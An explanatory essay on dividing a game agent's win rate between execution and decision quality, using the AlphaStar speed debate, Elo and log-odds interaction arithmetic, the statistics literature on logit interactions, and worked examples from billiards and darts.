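# Why a game agent's win rate cannot always be divided between execution and decision quality

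## What is being asked when a win rate is divided between execution and decisions?

A game agent is a program that plays a game against people or other programs. Its win rate is its expected score against a stated opponent or set of opponents, from 0 to 1, with a draw worth one half. In a real-time game, an agent can win because it acts faster and more accurately than its opponent, or because it chooses better actions. People who watch an agent win tend to ask how much of its win rate comes from each source. They usually expect a percentage, but often no single percentage exists.

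The 2019 argument over AlphaStar illustrates that expectation. AlphaStar is the agent that the AI company DeepMind built for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players simultaneously gather resources, raise armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. The announcement a month later, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), attributed the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making, rather than superior click-rate". It based this partly on actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of a player's speed. AlphaStar averaged 277, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. Five days later DeepMind clarified that TLO's key bindings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's.

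Many viewers thought that those bursts had won the matches. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the replays and found that the important difference did not show in the averages. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa had the higher five-second peak, 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early, by flicking between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. In 15 games between professionals, players mostly peaked at around 200 to 350 APM during combat. AlphaStar never beat MaNa with a peak much below 500. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics supposed.

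One side attributed almost none of the win rate to mechanics and the other attributed almost all of it, but both assumed that it could be divided. Korzekwa came closest to doubting this when he remarked that speed can to some extent make up for poor strategy, and good strategy for a lack of speed. If so, either one alone may have been nearly enough to secure the same victory. He also ran a small informal survey (20 usable replies) in which respondents rated the importance of 12 possible causes of the result from 1 to 5, with peak APM and camera control rated highest. This format avoids the problem because the ratings, unlike percentage shares, don't have to add up to a fixed total.

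### Execution and decision quality

Execution, which players also call mechanics, is how quickly and accurately an agent carries out the actions it has chosen. For example, AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, units that can jump in or out of a fight using an ability called Blink. If a player decides to pull every badly damaged Stalker out of range, whether each one gets away before it dies depends on execution.

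Decision quality, or strategy, is how good the chosen actions and plans are, given what the agent can carry out. AlphaStar kept building workers past the point where human players often stop, and delayed its first new base to do so. Irpan, who writes about machine learning, judged this a reasonable plan in a February 2019 post, because spare workers soften the blow when an opponent raids them. Whether or not the plan was good, choosing it had little to do with how fast the agent could act. Decision quality still depends on what the agent can carry out, because a plan that calls for three attacks at once is good only for a player who can manage them.

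Execution and decisions overlap, as the argument over AlphaStar showed. StarCraft players divide the game into macro (running the economy) and micro (controlling individual units), but this doesn't match the division between decisions and execution. DeepMind counted AlphaStar's micro as decision-making, while its critics attributed it to speed. Both had a point, since micro, as Irpan observed, involves a stream of small, rapid judgments about when to engage and when to back off. Choosing which Stalker to move next is a decision, but a player who can move only one in the time available faces a different decision from a player who can move six. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* about the later version of AlphaStar, which had to prioritise because they limited it to 22 non-duplicate actions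 in any five seconds.

Thinking time is also hard to classify. A professional can click faster than he can decide what is worth clicking on, so some of what looks like slow execution is slow decision-making. The definition above counts the time spent choosing as part of decisions. A delay between seeing and acting, which averaged 350 milliseconds for AlphaStar in the December matches, slows both execution and decisions.

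The distinction is still useful. The worker example and the Blink example are clear enough, but for the cases in between, an analyst has to choose a rule before calculating the numbers and then apply it consistently. Two analysts with different rules will measure different things under the same names.

### Four cells and two contributions

If the border between execution and decisions is settled, we can describe an agent by its execution level and its decision level. The win rate is a function of these two levels and the opponent. We hold the opponent fixed and allow each level two values, 0 for a weaker baseline and 1 for the agent under study. This gives four possible agents and four win rates, each labeled with two digits, the first for execution and the second for decisions. The win rates in this example are invented.

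| | Baseline decisions | Improved decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline execution | v00 = 0.10 | v01 = 0.80 |
| Improved execution | v10 = 0.70 | v11 = 0.95 |

Execution's contribution is a difference in win rate between two cells, but there are two such differences. If the baseline agent's execution is improved first, its win rate rises by v10 − v00 = 0.60. If its decisions are improved first, improving execution afterwards adds v11 − v01 = 0.15. The total increase from v00 to v11 is 0.85 in either case, so execution accounts for 71% of it when improved first and 18% when improved last. Both percentages come from the same four agents playing the same opponent, with no measurement error.

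With numbers like these, both camps in the AlphaStar dispute could have been right. The claim that speed alone would have turned a losing agent into a winning one is about v10 − v00, while the claim that the agent would still have won at a slower speed is about v11 − v01. The first difference can be large while the second is small, so people who each hold one of these claims can argue without disagreeing about the outcome of any game.

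The gap between the two contributions has a name, the interaction:

interaction = v11 − v10 − v01 + v00

Rearranged, this is (v11 − v01) − (v10 − v00), which is what execution adds when it goes last minus what it adds when it goes first. In the table it is 0.95 − 0.70 − 0.80 + 0.10 = −0.45. Swapping the two factors leaves the formula unchanged, so the gap is the same for decisions, which add 0.70 when they go first and 0.25 when they go last. Execution adds the same amount in both positions only if the interaction is zero. For example, if v00 = 0.20, v10 = 0.35, v01 = 0.45 and v11 = 0.60, execution adds 0.15 and decisions add 0.25 in either order, so execution accounts for 37.5% of the gain and decisions for 62.5%.

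A negative interaction means that the two factors partly replace each other. The interaction can also be positive. Irpan pointed out that older StarCraft bots issued thousands of actions per minute and still played nowhere near professional level, and wrote that "APM is nothing without a strategy behind it". Win rates of 0.05 with neither improvement, 0.10 with better execution alone, 0.15 with better decisions alone and 0.80 with both would fit that description. Execution then adds 0.05 if it is improved first and 0.65 if it is improved last. Most of the total gain of 0.75 appears only when both improvements are in place, so that part can't be credited to either factor alone.

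The match results available for AlphaStar in January 2019 give evidence about only one cell of such a table, v11, and they estimate it only roughly. AlphaStar won all ten games, but an agent with a true win rate of 0.75 would do that about once in 18 attempts if the games were independent. A different agent from the same training run also played each game. The APM counts do not fill any cell, because they measure how far apart the players were in execution, not how much that difference affected the win rate.

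DeepMind had one comparison of the right general kind. It trained two new agents, one that saw everything its units could see across the whole map at once and one that had to move a camera around as people do, and the camera agent came out almost as strong on the company's internal rating. That resembles v11 − v01, the value of an advantage to an agent that already decides well, and it was small. But the advantage in question was a wider view, and the experiment left click rate untouched. MaNa also beat a prototype of the camera agent in an exhibition game, after it had trained for just seven days. (Vinyals and colleagues did later vary the action limit itself, an experiment that turns on the choice of baseline.)

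Filling the other cells is also difficult because AlphaStar uses a single neural network for both decisions and execution. At each step, the network chooses what to do, with which units, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. An external action limit can weaken its execution, but there is no equally simple way to give it a weaker player's judgment while leaving its execution unchanged.

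### Elo ratings and log-odds

Win rate is also not the only number in which to write the four cells. Researchers often report an agent's strength as an Elo rating, after the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has one number, and a player who leads by d points has a predicted win rate of

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio p/(1 − p) of expected score to expected loss. A lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400), so every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and an Elo difference is the log-odds in different units: d = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)).

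| Elo lead | Odds | Log-odds (natural logarithm) | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 91% |

An analyst estimates ratings by finding the numbers whose predictions best fit the recorded results among a set of players. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. A rating therefore means nothing outside the set of players that produced it. Vinyals and colleagues write that Elo "has no intrinsic absolute scale". In the same paper, they set the rating of StarCraft II's built-in "elite" bot to 0 when charting the progress of training, but the same bot has a rating of 603 in their experiments on AlphaStar's components, where they set the rating of a bot that never acts to 0.

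The win rate that a rating gap predicts also depends on the rating formula. The formula printed in that paper has the constant e where the usual one has 10, so a 400-point lead predicts a win rate of 73% instead of 91%. Rating gaps from different papers are therefore not directly comparable unless the papers use the same formula.

The division of credit depends on the units. Against a single opponent, the win rates in the invented table above convert to rating leads of −382 points for v00, 147 for v10, 241 for v01 and 512 for v11. The total gain is 893 points. Execution accounts for 529 of them (59%) if it is counted first and 271 (30%) if it is counted last. Measured in win rate, its shares were 71% and 18%.

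### The four choices behind an answer

Any claim that execution accounts for a given share of the win rate depends on four choices, stated or not. One is the scale, because win rate and Elo can give different shares for the same games.

The split also depends on the baseline chosen. Korzekwa's replays support several readings of "human-level execution". One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215 APM, peaks usually ranged up to about 350, and Korzekwa could not rule out clean peaks of 400 to 450. An agent limited to 215 APM gives up far more speed than one limited to 450. A baseline for decisions is even harder to define, because there is no count like APM for them.

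The opponents also differed. TLO was not playing his usual race, one of three in the game, while MaNa was among the ten strongest specialists in his. A speed advantage may not help equally against both of them, or against typical players on the public servers.

The last requirement is a rule for sharing the interaction. In the invented table, execution's share is 18% if all of the −0.45 is assigned to execution and 71% if all of it is assigned to decisions. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, assigns half to each and gives execution 44%. Under all three rules, the shares for execution and decisions add up correctly, and the four win rates provide no basis for choosing among them.

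## Why is the same Elo gain worth different amounts of win rate?

Gains from execution and decisions can add up in Elo but not in win rate. Suppose that better execution raises an agent's rating by 200 points whether its decisions are good or bad, and that better decisions raise it by 200 points whether its execution is fast or slow. The interaction in Elo is then zero, and each factor accounts for half of the 400-point gain. In win rate, however, each factor's share usually depends on which one is improved first, because the curve that converts a rating lead into a win rate is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

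### The slope of the curve

The slope follows from the Elo formula. A lead of d points means odds of p/(1 − p) = 10^(d/400), and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (ln 10/400) × d

The right-hand side rises by the same amount, ln 10/400 or about 0.00576, with every Elo point. The left-hand side has derivative 1/(p(1 − p)) with respect to p. So for a small change in the lead, the change in p divided by p(1 − p) must equal 0.00576 times the change in d. Rearranging gives the win rate gained per Elo point:

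slope = (ln 10/400) × p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the players are evenly matched. One Elo point is then worth 0.00576 × 0.25 = 0.00144, or about 0.14 percentage points of win rate.

| Current win rate | Percentage points gained per Elo point |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.144 |
| 76.0% or 24.0% | 0.105 |
| 90.9% or 9.1% | 0.048 |
| 97% or 3% | 0.017 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.006 |

An extra Elo point therefore raises the win rate about 25 times as much for a player who wins 50% of the time as for one who wins 99% of the time.

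### Two improvements of 200 points

The two 200-point improvements show how this affects the four-cell table. The example uses three opponents: one rated the same as the baseline agent, one 200 points above it and one 600 points above it. Because the improvements are the same size, v10 and v01 are equal, and one column can hold both.

| Opponent's rating | Neither improvement | One improvement | Both improvements | Interaction (percentage points) |
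|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the baseline agent | 50.0% | 76.0% | 90.9% | −11.0 |
| 200 points above it | 24.0% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 0 |
| 600 points above it | 3.1% | 9.1% | 24.0% | +8.9 |

Against the equal opponent, the first improvement adds 26.0 percentage points and the second adds 14.9, whichever order they come in. The first starts at 50%, where the curve is steepest, and the second starts at 76%, where the slope is a quarter lower. Execution therefore accounts for 63% of the gain if it comes first and 37% if it comes second.

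Against the strongest opponent, the order has the opposite effect. The first improvement adds 6.0 points because the agent starts on the flat bottom of the curve. The second adds 14.9 because the agent has reached the point where the curve begins to climb. Execution therefore accounts for 29% of the gain if it is improved first and 71% if it is improved second.

The agent is the same in both rows, and each improvement is always worth exactly 200 Elo points. But an analyst who saw only the top row would conclude that execution and decisions partly replace each other, while one who saw only the bottom row would conclude that each makes the other more valuable.

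The sign of the interaction follows a simple rule. When two improvements of any size add up in Elo, their interaction in win rate is zero if the opponent's rating lies exactly halfway between the baseline agent's and the fully improved agent's. It is negative against weaker opponents than that and positive against stronger ones. (What happens when an analyst averages over a mixture of opponents is a separate problem.)

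### Ceilings and floors

Because the curve is flat at the top, a large loss of skill barely changes the win rate against a weak opponent (a ceiling effect). Suppose the fully improved agent leads its opponent by 800 points and wins 99.0% of its games. If a researcher removes its better execution, the agent loses 200 points, but its win rate only falls to 96.9%. In 100 games without draws, the fully improved agent would lose about one and the weakened agent about three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Against an evenly matched opponent, the same 200-point loss would cut the win rate from 50% to 24%.

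Against the weak opponent, removing either execution or decision quality alone lowers the win rate by only 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tests only against this opponent, removing one ability at a time, could conclude that each hardly matters. But removing both lowers the win rate by 8.1 points, nearly twice the sum of the two separate losses.

A short winning streak, such as AlphaStar's ten straight wins, is even weaker evidence of how much skill an agent could lose and still win. An agent that wins 99.0% of its games would win ten independent games in a row about 91% of the time. After losing 200 Elo points, it would still do so about 73% of the time, and after losing 400 points, about 39% of the time.

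An Elo gain also adds little to the win rate when an agent loses almost every game. An agent rated 800 points below its opponent wins 1.0% of its games, and a 200-point improvement raises that to just 3.1%. Someone who saw so small an increase might reasonably give up on the training method that produced it, although the same improvement would have added 26 percentage points against an opponent that started with the same rating as the agent.

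Both effects also occur outside games. *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models* (Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd) describes the same S-shaped curve for yes-or-no outcomes in health research, using a patient's age as the example. An extra year changes the probability in the middle of the curve but has almost no effect at either end.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians have argued about this curve for two decades, mostly without any thought of games. Their standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes is logit regression, which adds up the contributions of several factors on the log-odds scale and then converts the total to a probability. With two factors the model is

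p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2

Here x1 could be 1 if the agent has better execution and 0 if not, and x2 could be 1 if it makes better decisions and 0 if not. The product term, β12x1x2, adds β12 to the log-odds only when both improvements are present. In the example of the two 200-point improvements, β1 and β2 are both 1.15 (200 Elo points in log-odds) and β12 is zero. Changing the opponent changes only β0.

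Researchers commonly treated β12 as the interaction. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that the interaction in the probability itself can have a different size and even the opposite sign. (Probit regression replaces the logistic curve with a similar one based on the normal distribution, and it has the same problem.) A year later Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, published software for calculating it correctly. For two factors that are either present or absent, their formula is the same as the one for the four-cell table. For factors that vary continuously, it is

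β12 × p(1 − p) + (β1 + β12x2)(β2 + β12x1) × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

If β12 is zero, the first part disappears but the second, β1β2 × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), remains. The factor (1 − 2p) is positive when p is below 50% and negative when p is above it. This is the continuous version of the sign change between the top and bottom rows of the table of opponents.

The effect also appears in real data. Norton and colleagues modelled whether 12,365 American adults had visited a doctor's office in 2000. In one model, the product term for age and education had a negative and statistically significant coefficient. The interaction in the probability was always negative among people whose predicted probability of a visit was about 80%, but it was positive for half of those at about 20%. In a second model, the product term for being male and uninsured was not significant, yet the interaction in the probability was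 large and significant for many people.

Norton and colleagues also report that Ai and Norton reviewed 72 articles from 13 economics journals that used interaction terms in nonlinear models. By their standard, none had interpreted the coefficient correctly. That standard assumes the researchers were, or should have been, asking about probabilities.

### Should curvature count as interaction?

Several methodologists think that an interaction in probabilities should count as an interaction, however it arises. In *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010) note that political scientists usually make claims about the probability of an event. If the claim is that one factor matters more when another is present, its truth depends on the probabilities. They show that a significant product term is neither necessary nor sufficient for a meaningful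 interaction of this kind.

Mize (2019), in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, defends the same position using the "natural metric" of the outcome. People either vote or don't, so if 40% of men and 60% of women voted, the natural summary is a gap of 20 percentage points rather than 0.81 in log-odds. Mize found that 50 of 53 relevant articles in the *American Sociological Review* had relied on the product term alone. The natural-metric argument also applies to games, where players either win or lose a match.

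On the opposing view, an interaction that comes only from the curve is not evidence of how the two factors work together. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls this a "mechanical" interaction (unrelated to game mechanics) and contrasts it with a "conceptual" one, in which the factors influence each other. In his example, someone who loves a house's kitchen enough to be almost certain to buy will hardly become more likely to buy because of roomy closets. The buyer may still care about closets as much as before.

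The course notes *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* add that the probability-scale test is nearly uninformative when the product term is zero, because the curve alone guarantees an interaction whenever two groups start from different probabilities, and a large enough sample will always detect it. The middle row of the table of opponents is an exception, because the starting points differ but there is no product term and no interaction in win rate. This happens only when the opponent sits exactly halfway, so the objection holds in practice.

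Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, argued that tests of these effects are not necessarily informative, and proposed ways of examining the effects without them. According to Simonsohn, Greene also objected to averaging the interaction over all observations, and recommended plotting it instead. An average would be misleading for the three opponents above, because their interactions of −11.0, 0 and +8.9 percentage points average −0.7, which would suggest almost no interaction.

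Researchers also disagree about whether to include a product term in the model. Rainey (2015), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, disputes the advice that researchers can omit it if they expect the curve alone to produce interaction. His simulations show that when this expectation is wrong, models without the term are biased toward finding interaction, sometimes heavily, and that including it removes most of the bias. Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2016), in *Bias and Overconfidence in Parametric Models of Interactive Processes*, found that many models give overconfident estimates of interaction when theory does not settle the shape of the curve. This matters for game agents because the Elo formula assumes a logistic curve.

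Simonsohn says the right measure depends on the question, and this seems true for game agents too. A team that wants to know how many more games its agent will win if it acts faster needs the full change in win rate, including the ceiling's effect. A researcher who wants to know whether fast execution makes good plans more useful needs to exclude the curve's effect.

Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), in *Stata tip 134*, recommend reporting more than one measure of interaction unless there is a strong theoretical reason to prefer one. They use a four-cell table with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10% and 19%. If these were an agent's win rates with neither of two improvements, with each one alone, and with both, each improvement would be worth about 130 Elo points. The first improvement adds 5 percentage points and the second adds 9, so the interaction is positive in percentage points. Each improvement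 multiplies the odds by 2.11, so there is no interaction in odds. The first improvement doubles the win rate and the second multiplies it by only 1.9, so the interaction is negative when measured as a ratio of probabilities.

Sometimes the choice of scale doesn't change the conclusion. *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes*, from the same course notes, uses records of traffic stops in San Francisco. Police searched the vehicle in 1.95% of stops of non-Black women, 3.83% of stops of non-Black men and 7.27% of stops of Black women. Without an interaction between race and sex, the expected rate for Black men would be 9.2% if the effects add in percentage points and 13.6% if they add in log-odds. The actual rate was 15.6%, so the interaction is positive on both scales.

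An analyst can also separate the two kinds of interaction within a single table. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues do this by calculating the fourth cell without a product term and comparing the result with the actual value. In the invented table from the previous section, the interaction was −0.45. If the two improvements had added up in Elo, the fourth cell would have been 0.988 instead of 0.95, and the interaction would have been −0.41. The curve therefore produces −0.41 of the interaction, and the remaining −0.04 comes from an overlap between the two improvements.

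That remainder is small in win rate, but it occurs near 100%, where small differences in win rate correspond to large differences in skill. The agent with both improvements is 258 Elo points weaker than the separate improvements would predict. It loses about five games in 100 instead of the predicted one.

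## Do execution and decisions interact in the game itself?

The shortfall of 258 Elo points in the invented table cannot come from the win-rate curve, because Elo ratings have no ceiling or floor. If a real agent showed such a shortfall, the cause would probably be in the game itself. For example, an agent that always pulls its damaged units out in time loses less in bad fights, so it gains less from learning to avoid them.

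The same check works for any four-cell table. If the order still matters after an analyst has converted the four win rates to Elo, execution and decisions depend on each other in play, or the logistic curve behind Elo doesn't fit the game. (Whether some other scale would make the contributions add up is a separate question.)

### How execution changes the value of a plan

Precise execution can make a plan viable. Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. One is a ten-step attack that wins if every step succeeds and loses otherwise. The other is a simple defence that wins 40% of games however accurate the agent is. If the agent completes each step 70% of the time, the attack wins with probability 0.70^10, or 2.8%. At 99% per step, it wins 90.4% of the time.

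| Accuracy per step | Always defends | Always attacks | Chooses the better plan for its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 2.8% | 40% |
| 99% | 40% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

An agent that chooses well still defends at 70% accuracy, so better decisions alone don't raise its win rate. Nor does better accuracy help an agent that always defends. Together, the two improvements raise the win rate by 50.4 percentage points, or 461 Elo points, and on both scales the whole gain comes from their interaction. The old StarCraft bots that Irpan mentioned, which were fast but had no strategy, are a milder example.

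The best plan can also depend on the agent's own precision. The inaccurate agent does 37 points worse by always attacking than by always defending, while the accurate agent does 50 points better. This is a crossover interaction, meaning that a change in one factor reverses which of two choices is better. The win-rate curve can't cause this reversal, because a higher rating always gives a higher win rate. In this example, the two plans are equally good at 91.2% accuracy per step.

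In the same table, the contribution of "better decisions" depends on how the analyst defines them. If the term means a particular plan, such as attacking, the contribution is negative for one agent and positive for the other. If it means choosing well given what the agent can carry out, the contribution is never negative, and is zero for one agent and 50.4 points for the other.

Precise execution can also make up for a poor plan. A billiards player who leaves the white ball in an awkward place has a hard next shot, but a very accurate player may make it anyway, so careful positioning gains that player less. Accuracy partly substitutes for planning, which makes the interaction between them negative. Korzekwa noticed the same kind of substitution in StarCraft.

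### A plan with n steps

A small model makes the rescue effect precise. A plan needs n steps, and each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. The agent wins only if every step succeeds, so

win rate = q^n

Suppose better execution raises q from 0.90 to 0.99, and better planning cuts n from 10 to 5 through a shorter route to the same goal.

| | Ten-step plan | Five-step plan |
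|---|---|---|
| q = 0.90 | 34.9% | 59.0% |
| q = 0.99 | 90.4% | 95.1% |

Planning adds 24 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes last. Execution adds 56 points if it comes first and 36 if it comes last. The shorter plan removes five chances to fail, which helps a lot when each chance is 10% but little when each is only 1%.

The ceiling also contributes, since the accurate agent already wins 90.4% of its games with the longer plan. Converting to log-odds removes the ceiling. The four cells become −0.62 and 0.37 in the top row and 2.25 and 2.97 in the bottom row. Planning adds 0.99 if it comes first and 0.72 if it comes last, or 172 and 125 Elo points. The contributions still don't add up, but they come much closer. If they had added up in Elo, the agent with both improvements would have won 96.2% of its games instead of 95.1%. The interaction in win rate is −19.5 points. The curve that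 converts log-odds to win rate produces −18.4 of these, and the dependence between the two factors produces the other −1.1.

The model also gives the value of planning at any level of accuracy. Let x be q^5, the win rate with the five-step plan. The ten-step plan then wins with probability x², so the shorter plan adds x − x² to the win rate. This is largest, at 25 percentage points, when x is one half, which means that q is about 0.87. In log-odds, the shorter plan adds

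ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(x²/(1 − x²)) = ln(1 + 1/x)

This has no peak in the middle. It falls steadily as accuracy rises.

| Accuracy per step (q) | Win rate, ten steps | Win rate, five steps | Gain in percentage points | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 3.0 | 607 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 14.0 | 337 |
| 0.87 | 24.8% | 49.8% | 25.0 | 191 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 77.4% | 17.5 | 144 |
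| 0.99 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 | 125 |

Planning raises win rate most for an agent of middling accuracy, but it raises Elo most for the least accurate agent. Even a nearly perfect agent gains at least 120 Elo points from planning, because halving the number of steps still halves the number of games it loses.

In most games, a player can recover from a failed step, and an opponent can interrupt a plan or force a change to it. The model leaves out these possibilities. Shorter plans may also need harder steps, in which case better planning would lower both q and n.

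### Billiards programs with adjustable accuracy

Billiards comes closer to this model than most games, because a player who keeps potting balls keeps the turn. In computational pool, a program chooses each shot, and a physics simulator adds a random error to the shot before calculating where the balls go. An experimenter can therefore change a program's accuracy without changing its planning, which is hard to do with a single neural network like AlphaStar's.

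Archibald, Altman and Shoham (2010) used this in *Success, Strategy and Skill* to vary execution and planning separately. In his doctoral thesis, *Skill and billiards*, Archibald (2011) says the work was motivated by the question of whether higher execution skill rewards more strategic play. Someone might expect this because a player who can put the white ball exactly where he wants it seems to have the most use for a plan several shots long.

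They ran programs of differing planning ability at different levels of accuracy, which they set by changing the size of random errors drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They measured success by how often a program won off the break, meaning that it cleared the table in its opening turn before its opponent had a shot.

In experiments, planning contributed most when execution was imperfect, even though a perfectly accurate player would be expected to have the most use for it. The accuracy at which planning helps most may also depend on whether the experimenter gives the agent more time to plan or a better planning program, because both count as improvements in decision quality.

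Good planning can offset only so much inaccuracy. If a strong planner's execution errors grow large enough, a weaker planner with perfect execution will do better. The size of error at which the two do equally well would roughly measure the difference in their planning, in units of accuracy, but it would not show how much of the success is due to planning or execution. That measure could change if the weaker planner also made execution errors.

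The finding that planning helps most when execution is imperfect is weaker evidence of real dependence than it looks. Clearing a table requires potting a series of balls without a miss, which is close to the q^n model. In that model, the benefit of better planning peaks at middling accuracy when measured in win rate, but has no such peak in log-odds. Part of the billiards pattern may therefore be a ceiling effect at high accuracy and a floor effect at low accuracy. Comparing the results in log-odds at each noise level would help show how large that part is.

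Winning off the break is also a narrower measure than winning a match. It doesn't capture the benefit of leaving the opponent in a bad position, which is one of the main uses of planning for a player who expects to miss. Planning could therefore help more at high noise in full matches than it did in this experiment.

### Where to aim at a dartboard

Darts gives a clearer example of dependence, because the best decision changes with the player's accuracy. A dartboard has 20 numbered wedges and a bullseye in the centre worth 50 points. A narrow ring triples the value of a wedge, so treble 20, worth 60, is the highest score on the board. But 20 lies between 1 and 5, so a player who misses sideways scores very little. Treble 19 is worth 57, but it lies between 3 and 7, so a sideways miss scores more on average.

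Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, in *A Statistician Plays Darts* (2011), worked out where players of different accuracy should aim. Their simplest model assumes that darts land around the point of aim with a bell-shaped error of the same size in every direction. For each possible aim, the model averages the scores for the places the dart could land, which gives a map of expected scores across the board. They also wrote a program that draws a personal map for anyone who enters the scores of about 50 darts thrown at the bullseye.

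Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, repeated the calculation while gradually increasing the error. The best target stays inside treble 20 until the standard deviation of the error reaches 16 millimetres. It then jumps across the board to treble 19, and with larger errors it moves through the 7 and the 16 towards the bullseye. *Analysing the standard dartboard*, another reconstruction of the model, puts the jump at about 17 millimetres. Researchers at Aberdeen University had found the same jump by 2007 (The Register, 2007). They measured the spread of real throws by pinning paper to the board in a local pub.

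A rough calculation explains where the jump occurs. Suppose a dart lands in the intended wedge with probability s and is otherwise equally likely to land in either neighbour. The calculation ignores the treble ring, which multiplies every wedge alike. Aiming at 20 is then worth 20s + 3(1 − s) points on average, because its neighbours, 1 and 5, average 3. Aiming at 19 is worth 19s + 5(1 − s). The two values are equal when s is two thirds. At the distance of the treble ring, a wedge is about 32 millimetres wide, so two thirds of the darts land inside it when the sideways error has a standard deviation of about 17 millimetres.

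This suggests that sideways accuracy matters most in choosing between 20 and 19, and Füllgraf and Gemmer's other results support it. They also tried errors twice as large in one direction as in the other. The jump came at a sideways error of 18 millimetres in both cases, although the vertical error was 9 millimetres in one and 36 in the other. Beyond the jump, the shape of the error matters more. When the vertical error is twice the sideways error, which is probably closer to how most people throw, the best target moves on to the 11 once the sideways error passes 23 millimetres. *Analysing the standard dartboard* gives a tilted error pattern for which the best target is treble 15. Describing a player's execution as a single level, 0 or 1, hides these differences.

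Switching from treble 19 to treble 20 therefore raises an accurate player's score and lowers an inaccurate player's. A perfect player gains 3 points per dart. According to Tibshirani's figures, reported in The Conversation, a poor player who aims at treble 20 averages 10.2 points per dart, less than the 12.8 from throwing at random. For players whose error is 60 millimetres, Tibshirani recommends aiming slightly below and to the left of the centre.

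Better accuracy also makes knowing where to aim less valuable to a player who has always aimed at treble 20, but more valuable to one who has always aimed at the bullseye. The first player gains nothing from it when their error is 16 millimetres or less, and up to 7.5 points per turn of three darts when it is larger. The second gains about 30 points per turn with near-perfect accuracy, at most 6 when the error is 20 to 40 millimetres, and almost nothing at 60 millimetres.

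All of these differences are in average points, so they don't depend on the win-rate curve or show how many games a player would win by changing targets. The calculation also assumes that a player is equally accurate everywhere on the board, but Haugh and Wang (2023) found in *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* that a professional's accuracy varies considerably from one target to another.

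This variation can make the same decision right for one professional and wrong for another. In the usual game, each player starts on 501 points, subtracts every score and must finish on exactly zero. The last dart must land in a double, which is either the outer ring, where a wedge counts twice, or the inner bullseye. A player with 18 points left can aim at double nine to finish at once, or at single two to leave 16 and then try for double eight. Haugh (2024) describes Peter Wright choosing the single two. Haugh explains that Michael Smith's best target there is different because Smith is better at double nine than at double eight, while Wright is better at double eight. A spectator who didn't know how accurate each man was at each double might easily think Wright's choice was a mistake.

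### What strategy is worth to a professional

In a match, the best target also depends on the opponent's score. Haugh and Wang (2020), in *Play Like the Pros?*, measured how much this matters. They estimated the accuracy of the 16 best professionals of the 2019 season, then calculated two policies for each. One policy ignores the opponent and reaches zero in the fewest turns on average. The other takes both scores into account and is the player's half of an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only his own.

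Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium policy, taking the opponent's score into account raises a player's chance of winning a single game (called a leg) by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Most of the benefit comes near the end of a leg. In Haugh and Wang's example, Anderson needs 50 points and has one dart left in his turn. If his opponent, Aspinall, also needs 50, Anderson should aim at the inner bullseye, which would finish the leg. This gives him a 46.8% chance of winning, and other targets lower it by 15 to 20 percentage points. But if Aspinall needs 150, Anderson will probably get another turn, so he should aim at single 10, which would leave 40 for double 20. Aiming at the bullseye instead lowers his chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. Under the policy that ignores the opponent's score, he would aim at the bullseye in both cases.

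Decisions can matter more in professional darts than these small numbers suggest. The numbers measure only the gain from considering the opponent, because the policy that ignores the opponent already chooses the best target for the player's own accuracy and score. A bad decision, such as aiming at treble 20 with 50 points left, can do much more harm. If Anderson hit that target, he would exceed his remaining score and go back to 170, where he began the turn. Haugh and Wang did not estimate how far professionals fall short of their best strategy, because that requires dart-by-dart match records.

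They suggest two reasons why a professional might fall short: he may choose badly for the accuracy he thinks he has, or he may misjudge his accuracy. The second error makes decision quality depend on execution in another way. If a player's accuracy improves and he doesn't realise it, he will keep choosing targets that suited his old accuracy, so his decisions become worse relative to what he can now carry out.

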